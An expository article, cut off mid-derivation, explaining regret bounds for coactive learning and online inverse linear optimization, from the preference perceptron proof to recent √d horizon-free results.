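# Regret guarantees for learning an objective from repeated user corrections

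## What is being learned when a user corrects a system, and what does regret measure?

Coactive learning is a model of how a system can learn a person's preferences from their corrections. The system proposes something, the user responds with something better, and the system updates its estimate of the user's preferences before the next proposal. Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced the model in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), with web search, film recommendation and machine translation in mind. A related field, online inverse optimization, studies users who respond with the best available option rather than just a better one. The main theorems in both fields bound regret, which is the total utility the user loses over all rounds because the system did not yet know what the user wanted.

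### From an edited email to a protocol

Suppose an assistant built on a language model drafts a reply to a customer's complaint. The draft is long and stiff. The employee who has to send it cuts a paragraph, adds an apology and sends the result. When the next complaint comes in, the draft is shorter and warmer. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, use nearly this case to carry coactive learning over to large language models. The theory treats it as a sequence of rounds. In round t:

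1. A context x_t arrives, here the complaint. It fixes the choice set, meaning all the replies the assistant could write.
2. The system picks one object y_t from the choice set and presents it.
3. The user returns a correction ȳ_t, an object she likes better. If she sends the draft as it is, ȳ_t equals y_t.
4. The system updates its estimate of what she likes, and round t + 1 begins.

The system learns from a correction only that the user prefers her version, ȳ_t, to the system's, y_t. She never gives a score, and her version need not be the best possible. Shivaswamy and Joachims describe her as boundedly rational: she picks the best of the alternatives she considers, which are usually a small part of the choice set. In their search example, a user who gets the results A, B, C, D clicks on B and D. The system can infer that she would have preferred the order B, D, A, C, though another ranking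 may be better still. Similarly, an employee with forty complaints in the queue fixes what bothers her most and moves on. Since corrections don't show how large the improvements are, the theorems need a further assumption about their size, called α-informative feedback.

### Utility as a weighted sum

Most of the theory assumes that utility is linear. The system describes each object by a vector φ(x, y) of d measured attributes, and the user's utility is U(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y), the sum of the attributes after each is multiplied by its weight in w*. In *Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2015), the longer journal paper on the model, the system has access to φ but not w*, and the user doesn't know w* either. She can tell a better email from a worse one without being able to write down her weights.

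Take three attributes, each on a scale from 0 to 1: brevity, formality and warmth. Let the employee's weights be 3, 1 and 2.

- The draft has attributes (0.2, 0.9, 0.1) and so a utility of 1.7.
- Her edited version has (0.6, 0.7, 0.4) and a utility of 3.3.
- The best reply the assistant could have written has (0.8, 0.5, 0.9) and a utility of 4.7.

The system receives none of these three utilities. It can compute the difference between the attributes of the edited version and those of the draft, (0.4, −0.2, 0.3), and infer that w* gives this difference a positive value. This rules out every set of weights that would have rated the draft at least as highly as the edit. The simplest algorithm of Shivaswamy and Joachims adds the difference to the system's current weights, so that brevity and warmth count for more next time and formality for less. In this way, the system learns how the attributes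 trade off against one another. The overall scale of w* stays unknown, but it does not matter because multiplying all the weights by ten would not change any choice.

Until its weights match the user's, the system optimizes a proxy objective instead of her utility. The proxy is w_t·φ, where w_t is the system's weights in round t. It can be wrong in two ways. Its weights may be off, which corrections are supposed to repair, or it may leave out an attribute altogether, which makes it an incomplete objective. Suppose the employee also cares whether a reply reveals another customer's name, but no attribute records this. When she deletes the sentence containing the name, the only change visible in φ is that the email is shorter, so the system raises its weight on brevity.

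### Counting what the user loses

The regret of one round is the utility of the best object in the choice set minus the utility of the object that the system presented. In the example it is 4.7 − 1.7 = 3.0. Over T rounds, with y*_t for the best object in round t:

```
cumulative regret = sum over t = 1, ..., T of [ U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ]
average regret    = cumulative regret / T
```

Neither line includes the correction. The employee sends the customer a reply worth 3.3, only 1.4 short of the best, but the system's regret is still 3.0 because it is calculated from the draft. Leaving aside the user's time, this overstates the harm done by a writing assistant, but it is the right measure for a system that acts before it receives the correction.

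Here are five rounds, beginning with the draft above. The best available utility varies because some complaints allow a better reply than others.

| Round | Best available | Presented | Regret of the round | Cumulative regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.70 | 1.70 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 5.10 | 4.10 | 1.00 | 5.50 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 2.85 | 0.75 | 6.25 | 1.56 |
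| 5 | 4.40 | 3.80 | 0.60 | 6.85 | 1.37 |

The loss in round t is 3/t. If this pattern continues, cumulative regret is about 22 after a thousand rounds and about 43 after a million, and it grows without bound. Average regret falls to 0.02 and then to 0.00004, and it approaches zero because cumulative regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Slower learning can also give sublinear regret. If the loss in round t is 3/√t, cumulative regret after a million rounds is about 6,000, and the average is only 0.006.

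If instead the loss halves every round (3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on), the total never reaches 6, however long the interaction lasts. A bound on cumulative regret is called horizon-free if it does not grow with the number of rounds. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* with the example of a medical resident who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees what the attending physician chooses. Under a sublinear bound, the resident's mistakes can become rare and still add up without limit over a long enough career, whereas a horizon-free bound keeps the total harm finite.

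In the textbook *Online Learning*, Orabona (2019) traces the idea of regret to a 1951 review by the statistician Leonard Savage, who disliked the name, partly because it suggests that the loser eventually finds out what he lost. His objection fits coactive learning well, because a regret bound there applies to a quantity that neither the system nor the user observes. Neither can fill in the table above, since that requires knowing w* and the best object in every round.

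Experiments with real drafts have to measure something else, such as the amount of editing. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a user inserted, deleted or replaced over 200 rounds. GPT-4, a language model, simulated the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document: informal and short for an email to a friend, structured and respectful for a report to a superior. Learning from the edits reduced the total by 31 percent for summaries and 73 percent for emails. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, define regret in terms of edit cost. This makes the loss measurable, but it is a different loss, because the amount of editing doesn't always reflect how bad the draft was. Inserting the word "not"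 counts as one token and may repair the worst error in an email, while a tired user who accepts a poor draft unchanged adds nothing to the count.

### What "worst case" means here

Regret bounds usually hold for every sequence of contexts, including one that an adversary picks to make the system fail. Orabona introduces the idea with a game in which, each round, an opponent thinks of a number between 0 and 1 and the player tries to guess it. The player's loss is the squared error. If she always guesses the average of the numbers so far, her total loss over T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T more than that of the best single guess, whatever the opponent does. The proof requires no assumptions about probabilities, so this kind of guarantee suits a system whose future users and tasks may be nothing like its past ones.

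*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof that an adversary can make any deterministic rule for choosing among a fixed set of actions earn nothing. The adversary predicts the rule's choice and assigns a payoff of 0 to that action and 1 to every other. Some single action would have earned at least half the maximum, so average regret never falls below one half. In coactive learning, the adversary can choose the complaints and the possible replies, but the utilities in all rounds must follow from one w*, and deterministic algorithms can then succeed. The fixed w* also allows a more demanding benchmark. Hartline compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight, whereas coactive regret compares each proposal with the best object for that round.

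The classical model that Hartline reviews also assumes that an action affects only the payoff of its own round. In this model, a bad draft lowers the payoff for that round but has no effect on the user's next complaint.

### Other kinds of feedback

Corrections give a system more information than some forms of feedback and less than others. With full information, the system learns after each round what every option would have been worth. With bandit feedback, it gets a number only for the option it chose, such as a customer's star rating. In dueling bandits, surveyed in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018), the system picks two options and learns only which one wins. Regret there usually counts both options, so trying a doubtful candidate can add to regret. Tucker and colleagues place the standard method of training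 language models on human preferences in this group, because the model writes both of the responses that a person compares. An optimal demonstration, like the attending physician's choice, reveals the best option in the round. In coactive learning, the system chooses one option and the user chooses the other, so the user does the exploring. In Tucker and colleagues' tests on three language tasks, models learned faster from coactive feedback than from comparisons between two of their own responses, even when the corrections were weak or noisy.

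One edit can count as more than one of these types. Misra and colleagues use it as a demonstration (imitate the edited text), a comparison (the edit beats the draft) and a cost (the amount of editing). Imitation goes wrong if the user only partly repaired the draft, but the comparison still holds. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally distinguishes demonstrations, in which the user chooses among all possible behaviours, from corrections, in which the user chooses a change to the behaviour the system has just shown.

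Which type of feedback reveals the most about the weights depends on how much data there is. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a perfectly rational user, demonstrations, comparisons and corrections all reduce to inequalities on the weights, like those from the edited email. With five queries of each type in a test problem, demonstrations narrowed down the weights most, because a demonstration shows that the user prefers one option to many alternatives, while a correction shows a preference over only one. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed them down most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations.

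### Why this matters for incomplete objectives

People already design objectives for machines by repeated correction. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes an engineer who tunes a robot's reward function until the robot behaves well in every test environment, sees it misbehave in a new one, revises the reward and starts again. Language models now write and revise much of this reward code, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods for doing so. High scores did not guarantee good behaviour. On simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Most of the reward functions in the comparison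 were weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjusted the coefficients, so the process looks much like the protocol above, with w_t changing and φ fixed. A regret bound for such a process would limit the designer's total loss before the revisions suffice. But if no term in the sum measures force on the patient's arm, adjusting the coefficients will not add one.

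## How does coactive learning turn small improvements into a guarantee?

A correction may barely improve a draft. If an employee only deletes stray commas from her drafted emails, each edit is an improvement, but a system that learns from her edits will learn about commas and keep getting the tone wrong. To bound regret, Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore assume that each correction improves the draft in proportion to how much is wrong with it.

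### How large a correction has to be

Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback strictly α-informative if, in every round,

```
U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)  ≥  α [ U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ]
```

for some fixed α above 0 and at most 1. The left side is the user's gain, meaning the utility that her correction adds to the draft. The bracket on the right is the regret of the round. In the email example the employee gained 1.6 out of a possible 3.0, so the condition holds for any α up to 0.53. A bad draft calls for a large correction, a nearly perfect one for a tiny correction, and the best possible draft for none.

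No real user manages this every time, so the general definition subtracts a slack ξ_t from the right side:

```
U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t)  ≥  α [ U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ] − ξ_t
```

If α = 0.5 and on a busy day the employee sends a draft unchanged although it is 1.5 short of the best reply, she should have improved it by at least 0.75 but gained nothing, so the slack is 0.75. If she instead makes the email worse by 0.2, the slack is 0.95. With enough slack the inequality describes any user, even a malicious one. It therefore serves to record how far the user falls short, and the total slack will reappear in the regret bound. In the 2012 paper slack is never negative. In the journal version, Shivaswamy and Joachims turn the inequality into an equation and allow negative slack, so that a round in which the user recovers more than the fraction α makes up for one in which she recovers less.

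A third version, expected α-informative feedback, asks for the gain only on average over the user's possible responses to a given draft:

```
E_t[ U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ]  ≥  α [ U(x_t, y*_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ] − ξ̄_t
```

If the employee improves the draft by 1.6 with probability 0.8 and worsens it by 1.4 with probability 0.2, her expected gain is 1.0. That is a third of the available 3.0, so the feedback in this round is informative in expectation with α = 1/3 and no slack, even though one edit in five is harmful.

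### The preference perceptron

The algorithm takes its name from the perceptron, an early method for learning to classify. It fits in a few lines:

```
w_1 = 0
for t = 1, ..., T:
    observe the context x_t
    present y_t, an object with the largest w_t·φ(x_t, y)
    receive the correction ȳ_t
    w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t)
```

All weights start at zero, so every object ties in round one and the first proposal is arbitrary. After that, the system always presents the object that scores highest under its current weights, and never tries one just to see how the user reacts. A search engine can find the best object by sorting documents by score, but in other applications finding it can be very hard. The last line is the update from the email example. If the user changes nothing, the weights stay as they are.

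The algorithm has no settings to tune, since a fixed step size would only change the scale of the weights. The system also doesn't need to store old corrections, because the weights are their sum.

### The bound and its proof

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011), in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, first proved the following bound, and the later papers keep it:

```
average regret  ≤  (1 / αT) · Σ ξ_t  +  2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)
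```

R is the largest length an attribute vector can have, ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's weight vector, and the sum runs over all T rounds. The first term is the average slack divided by α, and it remains if the user keeps falling short. The second term shrinks to zero as T grows, and quadrupling T halves it.

The proof combines two facts about the system's final weights. Each correction that helps the user pushes the weights toward w*, so if she kept making large improvements, the weights would have to move far in that direction. But they can't move that far, because the system keeps choosing the object it currently rates highest. So the improvements must become small, and if they are in proportion to the regret, the regret must become small too.

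Write Δ_t for φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t), the vector that the algorithm adds in round t. Expanding the square gives

```
‖w_{t+1}‖²  =  ‖w_t‖² + 2 w_t·Δ_t + ‖Δ_t‖²  ≤  ‖w_t‖² + 4R²
```

The middle term is zero or negative. The system presented y_t because no object in the choice set scored higher under w_t, and the correction is one of those objects, so w_t·φ(x_t, ȳ_t) is at most w_t·φ(x_t, y_t). The last term is at most 4R² because two vectors of length at most R differ by at most 2R. The squared length starts at zero and grows by at most 4R² each round, so after T rounds it is at most 4R²T, and the length of w_{T+1} is at most 2R√T. T updates of length 2R in the same direction would give a length of 2RT. The bound here is smaller because no update has a positive component along the current weights.

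This part of the proof assumes that the attributes are bounded and that the system maximizes its own objective over a choice set that includes the correction. It does not yet involve the user's preferences. The argument can fail if the solver is approximate, or if an employee writes a reply the system could not have produced, since that reply might score higher under the system's weights than anything on its list.

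They come in when one takes the product of the final weights with w*. Since the final weights are the sum of all the updates,

```
w*·w_{T+1}  =  Σ w*·Δ_t  =  Σ [ U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ]
```

which is the user's total gain over all rounds. The calculation requires a linear utility in attributes that the system can represent, and the same w* from beginning to end. If her weights changed halfway through, the gains would no longer add up to a product with a single vector.

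The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a fact of geometry that needs no further assumption, puts the two parts together. The product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths, so

```
Σ [ U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t) ]  ≤  ‖w*‖ · ‖w_{T+1}‖  ≤  2R‖w*‖√T
```

This is already a guarantee of a sort, and it holds without any assumption about how good the corrections are. For example, if R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, no user can improve on the system's proposals by 0.1 or more in each of 401 consecutive rounds, because her total gain would be at least 40.1 and the limit is 2√401, or about 40.05.

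What remains is to get from gains to regret. By the definition of α-informative feedback, the gain in each round is at least α times the regret minus the slack. Summing over the rounds gives

```
α · (cumulative regret) − Σ ξ_t  ≤  2R‖w*‖√T
```

and dividing by αT gives the theorem.

The fraction α enters only in this last line, so the algorithm can run without anyone knowing how good the user's corrections are. The inequality holds for every α at once, each with its own slacks, so we can use the α that gives the smallest bound. The contexts can also differ in every round. Shivaswamy and Joachims point out that with a finite number of contexts, it would be trivial to design algorithms with even lower regret.

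The same proof works for expected α-informative feedback if we take the expectation of each line. The only additional step is to use Jensen's inequality, which implies that the expected length of the weight vector is at most the square root of its expected squared length. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) reuses this argument for robots that learn from users who improve their trajectories. The underlying idea is that an optimizer can make progress without knowing the direction of steepest improvement, as long as its steps on average point partly in that direction. Shivaswamy and Joachims trace this idea to work by Polyak and Tsypkin from 1973.

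The proof resembles Novikoff's classical 1962 analysis of the perceptron, but it bounds regret instead of the number of wrong classifications. Novikoff's bound needs a margin, a minimum distance by which the true weights separate right answers from wrong ones, and the number of mistakes can be very large when the margin is small. The regret bound needs no margin, because when two objects are almost equally good, the user loses almost nothing if the system picks the worse one.

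A more general method that does not use the sign of w_t·Δ_t shows how much the guarantee depends on it. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021), in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, consider a robot whose teacher might take over the steering, choose between two actions or say something like "avoid doors". They turn each response into a loss function, run a standard online learning algorithm on these losses, and use a version of the α-informative assumption to convert the result into a bound on regret measured by the teacher's own objective. For coactive learning, they set the loss to 1 whenever the robot's action differs from the teacher's. The resulting bound on total regret grows in proportion to T, so it does not guarantee that average regret falls to zero. Schmittle and colleagues recover the √T bound only by going back to the perceptron proof.

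### An example with three items

Suppose the system chooses among the same three items in every round, with attribute vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The user's weights are (0.6, 0.8), so the items are worth 0.60, 0.80 and 0.98 to her. The system starts with zero weights and happens to present (1, 0).

| Round | Weights before the round | Presented | Correction | User's gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
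| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.7) | (0, 1) | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.7) | none | 0 | 0 |

The first correction shifts the system's estimate too far, giving the first attribute a negative weight although the user likes it. In round three the system repeats the mistake she just corrected, because one update wasn't enough to reverse the order of the items. From round four on it presents the best item every time, so the total regret stays at 0.74.

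Both R and ‖w*‖ equal 1 here. The user recovered 0.20 of 0.38 in round one and everything in the next two rounds, so her feedback is strictly α-informative with α = 10/19 (about 0.53). The theorem then limits cumulative regret to 3.8√T, which is 7.6 after four rounds, ten times the system's actual regret. Even a system that never learned would stay within this limit for the first hundred rounds, because the worst item adds only 0.38 to regret per round.

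Setting α = 1 gives a better bound. Round one then needs a slack of 0.18, and the bound becomes 2√T + 0.18, or 4.18 after four rounds. It drops below the regret from never learning in round 29. The slack is added only once, while the 2√T term keeps growing, so a larger α is worth a little slack. If the user fell short in every round, the slack would grow in proportion to T, and the smaller α would eventually give the better bound.

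Weak corrections also tend to do less harm than the factor 1/α implies. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated web searches with α = 0.1 and α = 1, regret differed by much less than the factor of ten in the bound. A simulated user who had to recover at least a tenth of the loss often recovered far more.

In the three-item example, nearly all the remaining gap comes from the length of the weights. After three corrections the weights are (0.4, 0.4), with a length of 0.57, but the proof allows for a length of up to 2√3, or 3.46. The Cauchy–Schwarz step adds almost nothing to the gap, since the product of the weights with w* is 0.56, exactly the sum of the three gains. The proof counts the term 2w_t·Δ_t as zero, but it was −2.00 in round two and −0.84 in round three. In those rounds the weights strongly favoured the wrong choice, so the corrections cancelled them instead of adding to their length.

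### Why the bound cannot be improved in general

An adversary can make those terms zero in every round. Shivaswamy and Joachims construct such a case with T attributes for T rounds. In round t, the system chooses between two objects with attribute vectors e_t and −e_t, where e_t has a 1 in position t and zeros everywhere else. Vectors from different rounds are orthogonal, so what the system has learned about earlier attributes doesn't help it with the new one.

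Whichever object the system picks, the user returns the other one. After T rounds, the adversary chooses a w* that makes every correction right. Entry t of w* has size 1/√T and the sign the system did not choose in round t, so ‖w*‖ = 1. The user always returned the better of the only two options, so α = 1 and the slack is zero. But in every round the system presented an object worth −1/√T when the other was worth 1/√T, so its average regret is 2/√T.

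With R = ‖w*‖ = α = 1, the upper bound for the preference perceptron is also 2/√T. It matches the lower bound exactly because every inequality in the proof is an equality on this sequence. Fixing w* at the end is legitimate against a deterministic algorithm, since the adversary could have run the algorithm in advance. Randomizing the choices doesn't help the system much. If the adversary draws the signs of w* at random, any system is wrong half the time on average, and its expected regret is half as large.

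However, the adversary needs a new attribute in every round, so with a fixed number d of attributes it runs out after d rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) left open whether better algorithms exist in that case. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) shows that they do when users return the best option, by keeping total regret below 13√d for any number of rounds.

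### Batches and other losses

A search engine with millions of users can't change its weights after every click, but it can collect k corrections and add them all at once. Because it used the same weights for all k proposals, the dot product of those weights and the sum of the k differences is still at most zero. But this sum can be as long as 2Rk. After T/k updates, the squared length of the weights can reach (T/k)(2Rk)² = 4R²kT, and the second term of the regret bound becomes 2R‖w*‖√k/(α√T). A system that updates every 50 rounds therefore needs 50 times as many rounds to get the same guarantee for average regret as one that updates every round. In tests with search and film data and batches of 10, 20 and 50, Shivaswamy and Joachims found learning slowed much less than that.

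Another variant multiplies the weights by a factor after each correction instead of adding to them. It assumes that the entries of w* are nonnegative and sum to 1, and it requires the number of rounds in advance. But its bound depends on the largest value of any single attribute rather than on the length of the whole vector, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. This helps when the system measures thousands of attributes and the user cares about a handful.

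Regret as defined so far counts one reply that falls 3.0 short of the best the same as three replies that each fall 1.0 short. To penalize large failures more, we can measure loss with a convex function of the shortfall. If we use the square, for instance, the single bad reply counts three times as much as the three mediocre ones together. For convex losses whose slope never exceeds a constant G, Shivaswamy and Joachims change the algorithm so that the updates shrink in proportion to 1/√t and, after each one, the system moves its weights back into a bounded region known to contain w*. Under strictly α-informative feedback, the average loss still approaches its minimum at the rate 1/√T.

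With slack, the convex bound contains an extra term,

```
(2G / αT) · Σ max(0, ξ_t)
```

in which negative slack counts as zero. A user who does better than required in one round can no longer make up for falling short in another. With a curved loss, the same amount of utility can matter a lot in one round and hardly at all in the next, so the two don't cancel.

If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves at least as much as some fixed parabola, a faster rate is possible. The algorithm also keeps a d-by-d matrix that records the directions of past corrections, and takes smaller steps in directions where it has already received many. With strict feedback, its average excess loss falls like d·log(T)/T. This is compatible with the lower bound for ordinary regret, because d equals T there and d·log(T)/T no longer shrinks as T grows.

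Ordinary regret is a linear loss with no curvature, so the faster rate doesn't formally apply. In the experiments, however, cumulative ordinary regret also grew roughly like log T. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) has since proved a bound of order d·log T on cumulative regret for users who return the best option. The algorithm uses a similar matrix, and the proof again combines the sign of w_t·Δ_t with Cauchy–Schwarz, but uses the matrix to measure lengths.

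### Experts who only make local improvements

The theorem requires the system to find the best object under its own weights, which is impractical for many planning problems. In the travelling salesperson problem, for example, the task is to find the best round trip through a set of points, but practical solvers return a route that no small change would improve. A dispatcher who corrects the route will also make small changes, such as replacing two of its segments, and stop when she sees no more worthwhile ones.

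Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, extend coactive learning to this case. They assume that the system's proposal is locally optimal, meaning that no single change available to the expert would improve it according to the system's weights. They also assume that every change the expert makes raises her utility by at least κ. They bound the number of changes she makes, which they call her effort, instead of regret.

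Local optimality complicates the proof. After several changes, the expert may arrive at a route that also scores higher than the system's proposal under the current weights. Then w_t·Δ_t is positive and the limit on the length of the weights fails. To avoid this, Goetschalckx and colleagues track the whole sequence of changes and learn from the last route that scores below the proposal under the current weights. The bound then covers only the changes up to that route, so the expert's total effort can exceed it.

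For the ordinary perceptron, they show that the average effort is at most 2R‖w*‖/(κ√T). They also analyse a version that multiplies each update by the number of changes, C_t, so that costly mistakes have more influence. The squared length of its weights is at most 4R²ΣC_t², while their product with w* is at least κΣC_t². Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

```
κ Σ C_t²  ≤  2R‖w*‖ · √(Σ C_t²)      and so      Σ C_t²  ≤  4R²‖w*‖² / κ²
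```

The limit on the expert's total effort doesn't depend on the number of rounds. With R = ‖w*‖ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the expert makes at most 400 changes. The same limit holds for the ordinary perceptron, although the stated bounds make it look much worse. The perceptron updates its weights only in rounds where the expert changes something, so it makes at most E updates, where E is the total number of changes. Replacing T with E in its bound gives κE ≤ 2R‖w*‖√E, and hence E ≤ 4R²‖w*‖²/κ².

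This doesn't conflict with the lower bound. In that construction, each correction gains only 2/√T, so κ can be at most 2/√T, and the limit on total effort is T changes in T rounds, exactly the number the user makes. In tests on route planning and document ranking, the cost-sensitive version did best in most settings. It did worse when the first few proposals needed very many changes, because they led to large updates that later ones took a long time to correct.

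A limit on effort is weaker than a limit on regret, because a route that the dispatcher can't improve with any single change may still be much worse than the best one. She will accept that route every morning without any effort, and the regret will keep adding up.

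## How does the total cost of learning grow with the number of attributes?

The bound for the preference perceptron grows like √T, where T is the number of rounds. No better bound is possible in general, but the example that proves this introduces a new attribute in every round. Most systems measure a fixed number of attributes d, so this example cannot continue past d rounds. Results from August to October 2026 show that when d is fixed, the total loss can stay below a constant multiple of √d, however long the interaction lasts.

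These results come from online inverse linear optimization, where the user returns the best object in the choice set, not just a better one. Gollapudi and colleagues studied the same protocol in 2021 as contextual recommendation, and both names are in use. To keep the formulas short, this literature usually assumes that attribute vectors and w* have length at most 1. For other lengths, the bounds on total regret gain a factor of R‖w*‖.

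### From √T to √d

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider obtained the first bound, of order √T, in 2017. They define the loss as how much higher the system's proposal scores than the user's choice under the system's weights, and reduce it by gradient descent. Each step adds a multiple of Δ_t to the weights, much as the preference perceptron does.

The next methods use each choice to rule out some weights. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel tracked a region that contains w* and took its centre as the next estimate, which gives a bound of order d⁴ log T. Gollapudi and colleagues improved this to d log T by choosing a different centre. They also proved the first horizon-free bound, but it is exponential in d log d. Ignoring constants, that is d^d, or 10^200 for a hundred attributes.

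These methods slow down as the interaction goes on, because each choice adds another constraint on the region. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimate that the d log T method needs at least d⁵T³ operations per round. They achieve the same d log T bound with the online Newton step, a standard algorithm whose number of operations per round doesn't depend on T. Sakaue's d log T algorithm, mentioned in the previous section, removes the part of that step that takes the most computation.

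Until August 2026, no one knew whether a regret bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds could be polynomial in the number of attributes, d. That month Dewasurendra (2026), in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*, proved a bound of order d, but the algorithm is too slow for more than a few attributes. In September Cai and colleagues achieved the same order with about d² operations per round. Later that month Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, lowered the order to √d, but the constant is 2²¹ (about two million) and the algorithm is not known to run in polynomial time. In October Gupta and colleagues reached √d with a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm and a constant below 13, so the total regret for a hundred attributes is less than 130.

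AI systems found several of these proofs. Cogentic, an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the main result of Cai and colleagues from a single prompt, and the researchers verified and extended it. Gupta and colleagues obtained their proof from Colosseum, an agentic system based on Gemini 4, and published a version for the proof checker Lean. Sakaue arrived at his √d bound in long discussions with GPT-6 Astra.

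The table leaves out constant factors. Its last column lists the work per round beyond finding the best object under the current weights. Most of the methods find that object once per round.

| Source | Method | Total regret | Grows with T? | Further cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | gradient descent | √T | yes | d |
| Besbes and colleagues | centre of a region | d⁴ log T | yes | polynomial in d and T |
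| Gollapudi and colleagues | centroid of a region | d log T | yes | polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | ellipsoid inside a region | exp(d log d) | no | polynomial in d and T |
| Sakaue and colleagues | online Newton step | d log T | yes | d² and a projection (d³ for a ball) |
| Sakaue | second-order perceptron | d log T | yes | d² |
| Dewasurendra | vote among candidate utilities | d | no | about T^d tests and a hard search |
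| Cai and colleagues | variable metric | d | no | d² |
| Sakaue | matrix weights, randomized | √d on average | no | up to (dT)^O(d) optimizations and further work |
| Gupta and colleagues | variable metric with revocation | √d | no | td² + t²d in round t |

A variant of the last algorithm skips very small updates and needs about d² log T operations per round on average. It is still unknown whether √d regret is possible when the number of operations per round doesn't depend on T.

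### The cutting-plane game

The two variable-metric proofs first turn the problem into a game about finding a hidden point, a reduction that goes back to Gollapudi and colleagues. The point w* lies somewhere within distance R of the origin. In each round:

1. The learner names a point w_t.
2. An adversary, who has seen w_t, answers with a direction v_t of length 1 for which (w* − w_t)·v_t is at least zero.
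3. The learner loses r_t = (w* − w_t)·v_t, without seeing this number.

The answer shows the learner which side of a plane w* is on. The plane passes through w_t and is perpendicular to v_t, and the loss is the distance from w* to the plane.

To play this game with a user, the system uses w_t as its weights and presents the object that scores highest under them. If the user returns something different, the system again computes the difference in attributes, Δ_t. Two inequalities hold:

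```
w_t·Δ_t ≤ 0      the system presented the best object under w_t
w*·Δ_t  ≥ 0      the user likes the correction at least as much
```

Subtracting the first from the second shows that (w* − w_t)·Δ_t is at least w*·Δ_t, which is at least zero. The direction of Δ_t is therefore a legal answer in the game. Since Δ_t has length at most 2, the user's gain w*·Δ_t is at most 2r_t, so her total gain is at most twice the learner's total loss in the game. If she always returns the best object, her gain equals the regret.

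The perceptron proof also uses the first inequality. The main difference is how the learner chooses its next point. Older methods cut pieces off the region that contains w* and measure progress by its volume. When the region is 1/T across in every direction, about T^−d of the original volume is left. If each cut removes a fixed fraction of the remaining volume, reaching that size takes on the order of d log T cuts. After that, the loss in each round is at most about 1/T, so the later losses add up to at most a constant. The bound still grows with log T because a larger T requires a smaller region.

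### What the matrix records

Cai and colleagues keep no region. Besides its weights, their algorithm stores a d-by-d matrix H, called a metric. For any direction u of length 1, the number uᵀHu measures how much the corrections so far have revealed along u. It starts at 1 in every direction. With η for the step size, the update after each correction is

```
s_t     = √( v_tᵀ H_t⁻¹ v_t )
H_{t+1} = H_t + (τ / s_t) · v_t v_tᵀ
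w_{t+1} = w_t + η · H_{t+1}⁻¹ v_t
```

The first line measures how unfamiliar the correction's direction is, with s_t equal to 1 for a direction at right angles to all earlier ones and approaching 0 for one that has come up many times. The second line, which the paper calls a stretch, increases H along v_t. The third moves the weights towards the correction, taking shorter steps in more familiar directions. By contrast, the preference perceptron adds the whole difference every time, so a correction about tone moves the weights as far in the thousandth round as in the first.

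The proof follows the squared distance from the weights to w*, measured with H:

```
D_t² = (w_t − w*)ᵀ H_t (w_t − w*)
```

Each round changes it in three ways. Moving towards the correction lowers it by 2ηr_t, but the step may go too far, which adds at most η²s_t². Stretching the metric adds (τ/s_t)·r_t², because the same gap between w_t and w* counts for more afterwards. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality r_t is at most D_t·s_t, so the stretch adds at most τD_t·r_t. If τ is small enough that τD_t ≤ η, this uses up no more than half of the progress, and

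```
D_{t+1}²  ≤  D_t² − η r_t + η² s_t²
```

Summing over the rounds gives η·Σr_t ≤ R² + η²·Σs_t². The total loss is therefore finite if Σs_t² is finite.

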